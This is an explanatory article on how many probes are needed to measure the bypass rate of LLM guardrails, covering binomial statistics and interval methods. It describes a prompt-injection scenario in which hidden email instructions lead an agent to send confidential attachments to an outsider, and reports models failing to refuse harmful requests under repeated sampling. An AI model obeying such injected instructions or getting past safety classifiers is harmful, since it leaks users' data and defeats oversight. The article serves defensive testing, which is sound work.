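# How many probes it takes to test a probabilistic LLM guardrail

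## Guardrails, probes and bypass rates

A guardrail is a control that inspects or constrains the input or output of a large language model (LLM), which writes text by predicting one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Companies place guardrails around chatbots and around agents, which are LLMs that can also read email, search documents or run other software for a user. Most guardrails are meant to block two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a message written to make the model break its own rules. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model processes, such as a web page or an attachment, so that the model follows it as if it came from the user. Many guardrails are themselves trained models and may stop an attack on one attempt but let it through on the next. Testing such a guardrail therefore means estimating the rate at which attacks get past it.

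In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a reason to expect that rate to stay above zero. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because a database engine can keep commands apart from data. An LLM has no such separation; it predicts the next token from all the text in its input. David C advises buyers to distrust any product whose maker promises to "stop" prompt injection, and to plan for the risk that remains.

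### Kinds of guardrail

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from Meta with three guardrails. PromptGuard 2 is a classifier, a small model (86 million parameters in its larger version) that scores each incoming text for how much it resembles a jailbreak. The operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks texts that score above it. AlignmentCheck uses a full-size LLM as a judge to review an agent's reasoning and actions so far and flag any departure from the user's request. For example, it should flag an agent that was planning a holiday and starts to summarise the user's private messages. CodeShield checks code that the model has written against fixed patterns for known security mistakes. Other guardrails, including Meta's Llama Guard, classify the model's answers as well as the user's messages.

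An allowlist is a list of permitted items, such as the addresses to which an assistant may send mail. The software checks each request against the list without predicting anything, so the control is deterministic. The same request always gets the same answer, and anyone can see why by reading the rule. If mail gets through to a forbidden address, there is a mistake in the list or the code that someone can correct, and repeating the test a hundred times adds no information. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article from the security firm NVISO, lists input validation, authentication and rate limiting among the parts of an AI system for which ordinary software tests still work. David C argues that designers should rely more on rules that limit what the system can do and less on detectors of malicious text.

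Fixed rules can still be incomplete. On code samples that people had labelled by hand, CodeShield found 79% of the insecure ones.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A guardrail built on an LLM may make different decisions about the same text, usually because of sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being drawn. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

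Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random sampling). Another LLM labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. Larsen tested the models' own refusals without a separate guardrail, but an LLM judge used as a guardrail produces its verdict by the same kind of sampling.

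A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, although *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that people who run evaluations often assume it can't. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long row of numbers can change the last digits of the sum. That order depends partly on how many users' requests the server processes together in a batch. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), traced the problem to batch sizes changing with the server's load. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a user different results, because the user can't control which batch a request joins. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one is picked, and the text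 diverges from there.

The size of this effect depends on whether one counts changes in wording or in verdicts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 6.3% of responses to identical prompts differed on a second run with greedy decoding. The text varied far more in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), where only 12% to 58% of responses were byte-identical, but only 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts on whether the model had refused changed. Larsen's figure at temperature zero is higher, at 5% to 12% of requests, but it covers five runs, and some of the changes came from the LLM that did the labelling.

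A tester who controls the server can remove the effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode that gives identical output whatever else is in the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Someone testing a hosted service usually can't choose such a mode, and sometimes can't set the temperature either. According to DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, cited in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting the temperature causes no error but has no effect.

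A classifier such as PromptGuard 2 has none of this randomness. It generates no text and computes a single score, which is the same every time for the same text, apart from rounding. The tester still cannot predict the next result, because some attacks score above the threshold and others below it, and the tester doesn't know which until they try them. The uncertainty comes from the choice of texts. Suppose one guardrail always misses the same 15 texts in a collection of 100, and another misses each of the 100 on 15% of attempts. Both let through 15% of attacks picked at random from the collection, and a tester can distinguish the two only by submitting the same text more than once.

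### What a bypass rate belongs to

A payload is the text or document a tester sends to check whether a guardrail blocks what it should. A probe is one submission of one payload, together with its scored outcome. A repeat is another probe with the same payload and settings. Sending 50 payloads four times each makes 200 probes, of which 150 are repeats.

The oracle is the person, rule or model that decides whether each probe counts as a bypass. If the guardrail returns "block" or "allow", the oracle only has to read the output. To judge whether an agent's plan has drifted, testers often use an LLM as the oracle, which adds its own randomness. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a study of research questions in astronomy, an LLM judge at temperature zero gave the same label on a second run 93% to 97% of the time. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing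 their meaning lowered the agreement further.

The bypass rate is the probability that a probe drawn from a stated set of payloads gets past the guardrail. The number means very little unless the set is known. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) ran the same version of LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner on several collections. On a large collection of standard injections, it beat the other detectors tested on most measures. On a harder collection, which mixes injections with harmless prompts written to look like injections, it caught one of 339 attacks (0.3%) at the threshold that blocks 5% of the harmless prompts.

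Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, submitted 1,445 prompts once each to ten guardrail models. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but 33.8% of the 145 new ones written for the test. These figures count both attacks blocked and harmless prompts allowed, so they are not bypass rates. The drop is far larger than the margin of error of about 8 points that Young gives for the smaller set.

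A measured rate also applies only to the version of the guardrail that was tested. In Meta's own tests, at a threshold that blocks 1% of harmless prompts, the first PromptGuard caught 21.2% of the attacks in a private English test set and PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers of hosted models may put a new model behind an old name without announcing it. The 97.5% figure also does not carry over to other attacks. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents under prompt injection, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that PromptGuard 2 lowered the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 7.5%, so more than 40% of the attacks that would have worked without it still worked.

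The configuration also matters, including the threshold, the temperature and the wording around the payload. When Young changed only the template in which Google's ShieldGemma-2B received each prompt, the model's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. The hardware can matter too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of processors, even with greedy decoding.

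### An email assistant with five guarded steps

The consequences of a bypass depend on where in a system it happens. An attack tree is a diagram of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal, with the controls at each step. Each node is one step and its control, and an attack path is a sequence of nodes from the attacker's entry to the harm.

In *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) considers a company's email assistant that reads messages, looks up internal documents, drafts replies and schedules meetings. An attacker sends it an email with hidden instructions. If every control fails, a request to summarise an email thread results in confidential attachments being sent to a stranger.

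| Node | Step in the attack | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hidden instructions survive the intake of the email | Scan for text that resembles instructions |
| 2 | The assistant retrieves the email into its working context | Labels for the origin of each text, and a filter by level of trust |
| 3 | The assistant's plan shifts to the attacker's goal | Goal-lock, which binds planning to the assigned task and detects deviation |
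| 4 | The assistant selects the tool that opens files | Restriction of tools according to the task |
| 5 | The assistant sends data to an outside recipient | Allowlist of destinations, and approval by a person |

Node 2 is a convergence node, meaning that several attack paths run through it. Poisoned documents and tampered responses from other software pass through the same retrieval step as malicious emails. The allowlist at node 5 is a fixed rule, but Schneider writes that the goal-lock at node 3 probably relies on an LLM-based classifier. If the classifier blocks 85% of attempts, the other 15% get past it on every path that depends on the node. These figures are hypothetical and don't come from a test of a real goal-lock.

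Schneider recommends testing node 3, the goal-lock classifier, at direct access. The tester calls the classifier by itself, feeds it payloads as if they had already passed the earlier controls, and records its decisions. Testing it by sending malicious emails to the assistant would take many more attempts, because only emails that get past nodes 1 and 2 count as probes of node 3. If one in ten gets through, 300 probes would take about 3,000 emails. Direct access gives node 3's bypass rate for payloads that reach it, but doesn't show whether a real email can get that far. For the most dangerous paths, Schneider still wants an end-to-end test.

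### From a count to a rate

Suppose the tester draws *n* payloads at random from a large stated set, submits each one once, and counts *x* bypasses. If every probe has the same probability *p* of getting past and no probe affects another, the count follows the binomial distribution:

P(*x*) = [*n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!)] · *p*ˣ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The part in square brackets is the number of orders in which *x* bypasses can occur among *n* probes, and the rest is the probability of each order. The natural estimate of *p* is *x*/*n*.

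The model holds even if some payloads are harder to block than others. If each payload in the set has its own probability of getting past the guardrail, a payload picked at random gets past with the average of those probabilities, which is *p*. The model therefore fits both a fixed classifier, for which each payload's probability is 0 or 1, and an LLM whose decision changes from run to run. It requires randomly chosen payloads and independent probes, so it doesn't hold if a tester repeats a payload or sends twenty rewordings of it.

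At the illustrative 15% bypass rate for node 3, the formula gives only about an 11% chance of exactly 15 bypasses in a test of 100 probes. About 97% of such tests would find between 8 and 22 bypasses, so two testers could report rates of 8% and 22% for the same guardrail without either having made a mistake.

A confidence interval expresses this spread for a single test. It is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests. That share, usually 95%, is the confidence level. Half the width of the range is the margin of error, which depends on the number of probes and on the rate itself. For Google's model Gemma 3 12B, Larsen reports that 18.4% of the 876 requests got more than one label, with a 95% interval from 16.0% to 21.1%.

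The 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate. If a hundred testers each drew a fresh sample and computed an interval the same way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true rate, and no tester could tell from the data alone whether theirs did. Larsen's interval does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 16.0% and 21.1%. That probability would require an assumption about which values were plausible before the test, and the method does not include one. The interval also does not mean that 95% of later test results will fall inside it, because each later test has its own sampling error.

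The interval accounts only for random sampling error. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen reports results from two LLM judges. The share of requests that got more than one label was 32% with one judge (interval 29.0% to 35.1%) and 27.3% with the other (24.4% to 30.3%). Each estimate lies outside the other's interval, and Larsen attributes the difference to the change of judge.

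## Why a single pass or fail says little

Sending a guardrail one payload is a test with *n* = 1. The guardrail passes if it blocks the payload and fails if the payload gets through, but either result is compatible with a very wide range of bypass rates.

### What a pass implies

A guardrail with bypass rate *p* blocks each probe with probability 1 − *p*. If the probes are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that the guardrail blocks all *n* of them is

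P(no bypass in *n* probes) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This is also the chance that a test misses the weakness. At a bypass rate of 5%, one probe misses it 95% of the time, three probes miss it 86% of the time, and 59 probes miss it about 5% of the time. The table gives the same probability for other rates.

| Bypass rate | 1 probe | 3 probes | 10 probes | 20 probes | 59 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
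| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 20% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Even a poor guardrail often passes a short test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a version of Meta's Llama Guard, missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo. At that rate, it would block a randomly drawn AgentDojo injection 54% of the time, and it would block all three in a random draw of three about 16% of the time.

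The formula also shows which bypass rates a pass rules out. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the bypass rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. After one pass, the bound is 95%, because a guardrail that lets through 19 attacks in 20 would still block a single probe 5% of the time (1 − *p* = 0.05). Three passes lower the bound to 63%, and solving the formula for *n* gives the number of passes needed for any smaller upper bound.

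A single pass also does little to distinguish a good guardrail from a mediocre one. A guardrail with a 1% bypass rate passes a probe 99% of the time, and one with a 15% bypass rate passes 85% of the time, so a pass is only about 1.16 times as likely with the better guardrail.

### What a bypass implies

One confirmed bypass proves that the bypass rate is above zero. The bypass needs confirming because an unstable LLM judge can report one that didn't happen. A control that must never fail, such as the allowlist in Schneider's email assistant, fails the test after one confirmed bypass.

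By contrast, the designers of the goal-lock classifier in the same assistant should already expect some attacks to get past it. They need to know what share of attacks do, and they can learn almost nothing about that from one bypass. If the tester planned a single probe, drew the payload at random and saw it get through, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the bypass rate is 5%, so any rate from 5% to 100% remains plausible.

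Even that lower bound depends on how the tester found the bypass. Testers looking for weaknesses usually try many payloads and report the one that worked. A guardrail with a bypass rate of 1% will let through at least one of 200 independent probes 87% of the time. A report that shows the successful payload but omits the other 199 attempts is therefore no evidence that the rate is high.

Single results are just as unreliable for comparing two versions of a guardrail. Suppose an update raises the bypass rate from 5% to 15%, and the tester sends each version one randomly drawn payload. The two versions get the same result about 81% of the time. The new version looks worse in about 14% of comparisons and better in about 4%.

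### Experiments with repeated prompts

The formula also applies to repeats of one payload if the model draws a new random sample each time, but *p* is then the rate for that payload alone. Several researchers have repeated harmful requests to LLMs to see how often a model that refuses once keeps refusing.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat or vibration so that rare faults appear sooner. The test used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B. At temperature zero, each model answered every prompt three times, roughly as in an ordinary benchmark, and 100 times in a longer test. Another LLM labelled the responses.

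A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), has the same author, models, sampling plan and preliminary failure rates. It gives the number of prompts as about 225, but it appears to describe the same experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation. It reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three responses.

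With 100 responses per prompt, the share of failure-free prompts fell for all four models. Some drop was expected, because each additional response is another chance to fail. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of showing no failures in three responses, but only a 0.6% chance in 100.

Broadwater also concludes that short tests understate the risk, but the evidence for this is weaker. Sampling more responses reveals more prompts that fail at least once. It also makes the estimate of the average failure rate more precise, but it doesn't raise the expected rate. After three responses per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had nearly equal safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978. In the 100-response test, 7.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's were failures. The study's scoring rule gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for a missing refusal and nothing for anything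 worse. Under that rule, the labels from the longer test give scores of about 0.92 and 0.88. The number of responses can't explain why both scores fell so much, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

The failure count also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Broadwater converted the 9,000 responses from each of these two models into expected failures per 100,000 under three definitions:

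| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma often failed to refuse explicitly but produced essentially no gibberish, while 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses were gibberish. A guardrail tester faces a similar choice about what to count when an injection gets past the classifier but the agent ignores it. The tester should decide before the test whether to count classifier failures or successful attacks.

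Larsen ran each of the 876 requests five times at each temperature setting to measure how the verdicts change with temperature. The middle column below gives the share of requests that got more than one label, as a range over the four models. The last column gives the share of requests that a single response misclassifies, for Llama 3.1 8B only.

| Temperature | More than one label in five runs | Misclassified by one response |
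|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–12% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 10–18% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 11–20% | 7.2% |
| 1.0 | 13–24% | 9.7% |

When Larsen pooled all 20 runs across the four temperatures, one response misclassified 7.5% of requests, three misclassified 4.9%, and ten misclassified 2.2%.

"Misclassified" here means only that the label differs from the model's most frequent label. If a model refuses a request in four runs and complies in the fifth, the majority label is "refusal", and a single refusal counts as correct, but someone testing a guardrail would want to know about the fifth run. The single response is also one of the five that determine the majority, which makes agreement more likely. The last column therefore understates how much a tester can miss with one probe.

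The unstable verdicts were concentrated in certain kinds of request. Of the 112 copyright requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 89% were unstable, meaning that no label accounted for at least 16 of the 20 responses. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen suggests that the model's training is clear about self-harm but not about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. If guardrails behave similarly, a single probe will be most misleading for payloads near the edge of what the guardrail is meant to block.

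Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled one to five responses per prompt from models that included distilgpt2 and two small versions of Qwen 2.5. They counted a prompt as a successful jailbreak if simple automatic rules classed any of its responses as harmful. The success rate rose with the number of responses, with most of the increase coming by about the third. They recommend three responses per prompt as a practical compromise.

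The data don't fully support that recommendation. For a prompt with failure probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which can only rise as *k* grows. Five responses are too few to show where it levels off. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing all five times. The counts were also very small. With three responses per prompt, the rules found 16 successful jailbreaks for distilgpt2 and four for Gemma, so one wrong label among those four would change Gemma's success rate by a quarter.

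All three studies tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, without a separate guardrail in front of it. Most of the models are small, and several are years old. The experiments show how a single response can mislead, but their percentages aren't good estimates for guardrails now in use.

### Setting the temperature to zero

One objection is that a tester can set the temperature to zero. The guardrail should then give the same verdict on a payload every time, so one probe per payload should be enough.

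Some evidence suggests that verdicts vary little at temperature zero. In Larsen's test, a single response at that setting matched the majority label for 98.7% of requests. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail model for checking the individual steps an agent takes, reports repeating each evaluation three times with greedy decoding, restarting the server before each repetition. The standard deviation of every score was below one percentage point. The *StepGuard* scores cover whole benchmarks, however, and a total can stay the same while verdicts on single payloads change in opposite directions.

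In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as a guardrail that approves or blocks an agent's next action. They tested it on 64 actions, half of them unsafe, and submitted each version of each action three times at temperature zero. One version changed only the spacing and line breaks. The overall share of blocks fell by just 1.6 percentage points, but the guardrail blocked two actions more often than before and two others less often. With three calls per version, it's hard to say whether the new spacing caused these changes or the model would have varied anyway. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend that testers report how often a guardrail gives different verdicts on identical input.

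Other edits had larger effects. Replacing the names of the agent's tools with meaningless codes raised the share of blocks by 11.5 points. The same edit changed it by only one point when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the guardrail, so the sensitivity varies by model. Haiku's decisions changed only on safe actions, and it blocked every unsafe action on every call. That is reassuring, but the test included only 32 unsafe actions, which were not a random sample. Even with a random sample, a guardrail with a 9% bypass rate would block all 32 attacks about 5% of the time.

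Even a perfectly repeatable guardrail can change its verdict when the text around a payload changes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran a version of TS-Guard, a model trained to check agents' actions, in a fully deterministic setup. When they reworded the tag that marks outside content, its verdict changed on three of the 64 actions. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines the effect of adding retrieved documents to the text that a guardrail checks. With five documents added, guardrails that check users' requests changed their verdicts on about 14% of safe requests and a similar share of unsafe ones. Adding harmless Wikipedia articles made a "safe" verdict more likely. In the email assistant, the same hidden instruction could arrive in many threads and next to different documents, so a test of one exact text would not cover the others.

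The test also has to run at the same temperature as the deployed system. A lower temperature is not always safer. Broadwater estimated that GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8% of the time at temperature zero and about 3% of the time at 0.8.

Even with identical settings and perfectly repeatable verdicts, the tester doesn't know in advance which payloads will get through. If the tester draws *n* payloads at random from a large collection, the chance of seeing no bypass is therefore still (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the share of payloads that always get through. Temperature zero does make the test more efficient if the verdicts really do repeat, because the tester learns nothing from sending the same payload twice and can use every probe for a new one.

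## How many probes it takes to estimate a bypass rate

Before a test, the tester has to choose a margin of error and a confidence level. The number of probes needed depends on both, and on the bypass rate, which the tester doesn't know yet.

### The margin-of-error formula

Score each probe 1 if the payload gets past the guardrail and 0 if the guardrail blocks it. The estimated rate *x*/*n* is then the average of *n* ones and zeros. Each score is 1 with probability *p*, so its long-run average is *p*. Its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is

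*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The standard deviation of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is therefore √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The margin of error *d* is thus 1.96 standard deviations. Writing *z* for the 1.96 and solving for *n* gives

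*n* = *z*² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

*z* depends only on the confidence level: 1.645 for 90%, 1.96 for 95% and 2.576 for 99%. Moving from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 73% more probes. Because the formula squares *d*, halving the margin takes four times as many probes. The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects how unpredictable a single probe is. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%, where nearly every probe gives the same result.

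The goal-lock classifier in Schneider's email assistant has a hypothetical bypass rate of 15%. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025 = 195.9 probes, which rounds up to 196. The table gives the number for other cases.

| Margin | Confidence level | Rate 1% | Rate 5% | Rate 15% | Rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 90% | 11† | 52† | 138 | 271 |
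| 5 points | 95% | 16† | 73† | 196 | 385 |
| 5 points | 99% | 27† | 127 | 339 | 664 |
| 3 points | 90% | 30† | 143 | 384 | 752 |
| 3 points | 95% | 43† | 203 | 545 | 1,068 |
| 3 points | 99% | 73† | 351 | 940 | 1,844 |
| 1 point | 90% | 268† | 1,286 | 3,450 | 6,764 |
| 1 point | 95% | 381† | 1,825 | 4,898 | 9,604 |
| 1 point | 99% | 657 | 3,152 | 8,460 | 16,588 |

The daggers mark tests that would find fewer than five bypasses on average, where the normal approximation is poor. One criterion in a statistics handbook from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is that *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) should both be at least 5, which takes 50 probes at a rate of 10% and 500 at a rate of 1%. The entry for a 1% rate is only 16 probes, and about 85% of such tests would find no bypass.

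The formula also assumes that the tester draws payloads from a very large collection, but many real collections hold only a few hundred. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates a system's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A bypass rate can likewise describe a fixed collection or the wider population of similar payloads. Suppose a collection holds *N* = 400 payloads and the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same text. Submitting all 400 gives the exact bypass rate for that collection. A random sample without duplicates needs fewer probes than the table shows to estimate that rate, because it covers much of the collection. The corrected number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*), which reduces 196 probes to 132.

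The reduction applies only to claims about those 400 payloads. If the tester treats them as a random sample of similar attacks, the tester needs the full 196 probes, and even testing all 400 leaves a margin of error of 3.5 points at a bypass rate of 15%.

### The rule of 300 probes

Schneider mentions a rule of thumb, "300+ probes for under 5% margin of error", and warns that it isn't universal. Under the formula, 300 probes give a margin below 5 points at 95% confidence only if the bypass rate is below about 27% or above about 73%. The margin is largest at a rate of 50%, where it reaches 5.7 points. At 99% confidence, the rule holds only below about 13% or above about 87%. At 90% confidence it always holds, since even a rate of 50% takes only 271 probes.

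For the goal-lock classifier, with a bypass rate of 15%, the 300-probe rule requires 104 more probes than necessary and gives a margin of 4.0 points. But 300 probes are too few for a guardrail like the Llama Guard version that missed 46% of AgentDojo injections, where the margin would be 5.6 points. The probes must also be independent. A tester who sends 30 payloads ten times each may learn much less than one who sends 300 independent probes.

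### Why the simple interval fails at low rates

After the test, the tester can replace *p* in the margin formula with the observed rate *x*/*n* and report *x*/*n* ± *d*, which is called the Wald interval. It works well when the test finds many bypasses and many blocks, but a good guardrail allows few bypasses.

One bypass in 40 probes gives a Wald interval from −2.3% to 7.3%, although a bypass rate can't be negative. Zero bypasses in 40 probes gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the guardrail is certain to block every attack. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often AI agents pass benchmark tasks without earning the pass, avoids the Wald interval because many of its rates are close to zero, where these problems arise.

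A less visible problem is that the Wald interval contains the true rate less often than its confidence level implies. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the interval contains the true rate for many combinations of the number of trials *n* and the true rate *p*. At a true rate of 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

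The drop comes from tests with exactly one event, which make up about 15% of all tests. With 591 trials, the upper limit after one event is 0.5006%, just high enough to include the true rate. One more trial lowers it to 0.4997%, so the intervals from all those tests now exclude the true rate. Coverage recovers as *n* grows, then falls again to 85.2% at 954 trials.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) made the same case for language model tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem). They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, with true rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Minitab, a maker of statistics software, reports average coverage of 90.1% for 50 trials. Both averages overstate how well the method works for guardrails, because they include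 many true rates near 50%, where it works best.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the Wald interval is usually adequate when its assumptions hold. But they argue that better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large samples, so nobody needs to decide whether a sample is large enough for the Wald interval. The results from Brown and colleagues make this argument stronger for guardrail testing, because even several hundred probes can be too few for the Wald interval when the bypass rate is 0.5%.

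### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and beta intervals

The Wald interval is inaccurate because it uses the standard deviation at the observed rate. To build the Wilson interval, we test each possible rate using the standard deviation that rate would produce, and keep the rates that fit the data. Suppose 6 of 40 probes get through, an observed rate of 15%. If the true rate were 29%, the standard deviation would be 7.2 percentage points. The observed rate is 14 points away, just within 1.96 standard deviations, so the Wilson interval includes 29%. The standard deviation at 15% is only 5.6 points, so the Wald interval ends at 26%.

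Solving for the two rates at the edge gives the formula, where *p̂* = *x*/*n*:

(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± [*z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²)] · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*))

For 6 in 40, the centre is 18.1% and the half-width is 11.0 points, so the interval runs from 7.1% to 29.1%. The centre is above the observed 15% because the formula shifts it towards 50%, though the shift gets smaller as *n* grows.

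The Agresti–Coull interval applies the simpler Wald formula to this centre. At 95% confidence, this is nearly the same as adding two bypasses and two blocks to the results before computing a Wald interval. In earlier versions of the NIST handbook, "Agresti–Coull" refers to the Wilson method.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which many programs label "exact", uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Its upper limit is the rate at which six or fewer bypasses in 40 would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which six or more would. It guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. Because the count can only be a whole number, the actual coverage is usually above 95% and the interval is wider than it needs to be.

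A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates were plausible before the test. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *x* bypasses in *n* probes, the prior updates to a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *x* and 1 + *n* − *x*, here 7 and 35. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves the 95% interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, a claim that an ordinary confidence interval does not support.

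The table applies each method to two results. The last column gives the share of 40-probe tests whose interval would contain a true rate of 5%.

| Method | 6 bypasses in 40 | 1 bypass in 40 | Coverage at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 3.9% to 26.1% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 87% |
| Wilson | 7.1% to 29.1% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 95% |
| Agresti–Coull | 6.7% to 29.5% | −0.7% to 14.0% | 99% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 5.7% to 29.8% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 99% |
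| Beta, uniform prior | 7.2% to 29.2% | 0.6% to 12.9% | 95% |

Most of the Wald interval's failures in the last column come from tests that find nothing, about 13% of the total.

The choice of prior makes a visible difference in small tests and matters less as the number of probes grows. Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. For one event in 30 trials, their table gives Jeffreys limits of 0.4% and 14.5%, while the uniform prior gives 0.8% and 16.7%.

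Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. Above 40, they find that Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull perform similarly and choose Agresti–Coull for its simplicity. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless guaranteed coverage is required. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a beta interval, and note that the free Python library SciPy computes both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson.

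For most guardrail tests, Wilson is the sensible default. Agresti–Coull saves little work when software does the arithmetic, and it can produce a negative lower limit. Clopper–Pearson makes sense when missing a weakness would have serious consequences. With 6 bypasses in 40 probes, its interval is only about two percentage points wider than Wilson's.

The Wilson interval is less reliable at extremely low bypass rates. If the true rate is about 0.18% and the tester sends 100 probes, about 16% of tests find at least one bypass. Even one bypass puts the lower limit just above the true rate, so coverage falls to about 84%. In those tests the interval overstates the bypass rate, which is usually the safer error for a security decision.

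Researchers in AI safety use several of these methods. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives Wilson intervals for its rates of unsafe responses. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, gives Clopper–Pearson intervals. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, uses the bootstrap, which resamples the test results, here a thousand times, and measures how much the miss rate varies between samples. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests, bootstrap intervals also contain the true rate less often than they should. If a test has no misses, every new sample has none either, and the interval again shrinks to zero width.

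Using the better intervals also changes how many probes to plan for. The margin formula gives 73 probes for an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 5 points. If 4 of those 73 get through, the Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 13.3%, so its upper limit is almost 8 points above the observed 5.5%. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Sample Size for Estimation* describes a stricter calculation that finds the smallest *n* at which both exact limits lie within the chosen margin of the expected rate. For the same rate and margin, that takes about 140 probes.

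With several hundred probes and a moderate bypass rate, the methods nearly agree. For 45 bypasses in 300 probes, the Wald interval runs from 11.0% to 19.0% and the Wilson interval from 11.4% to 19.5%.

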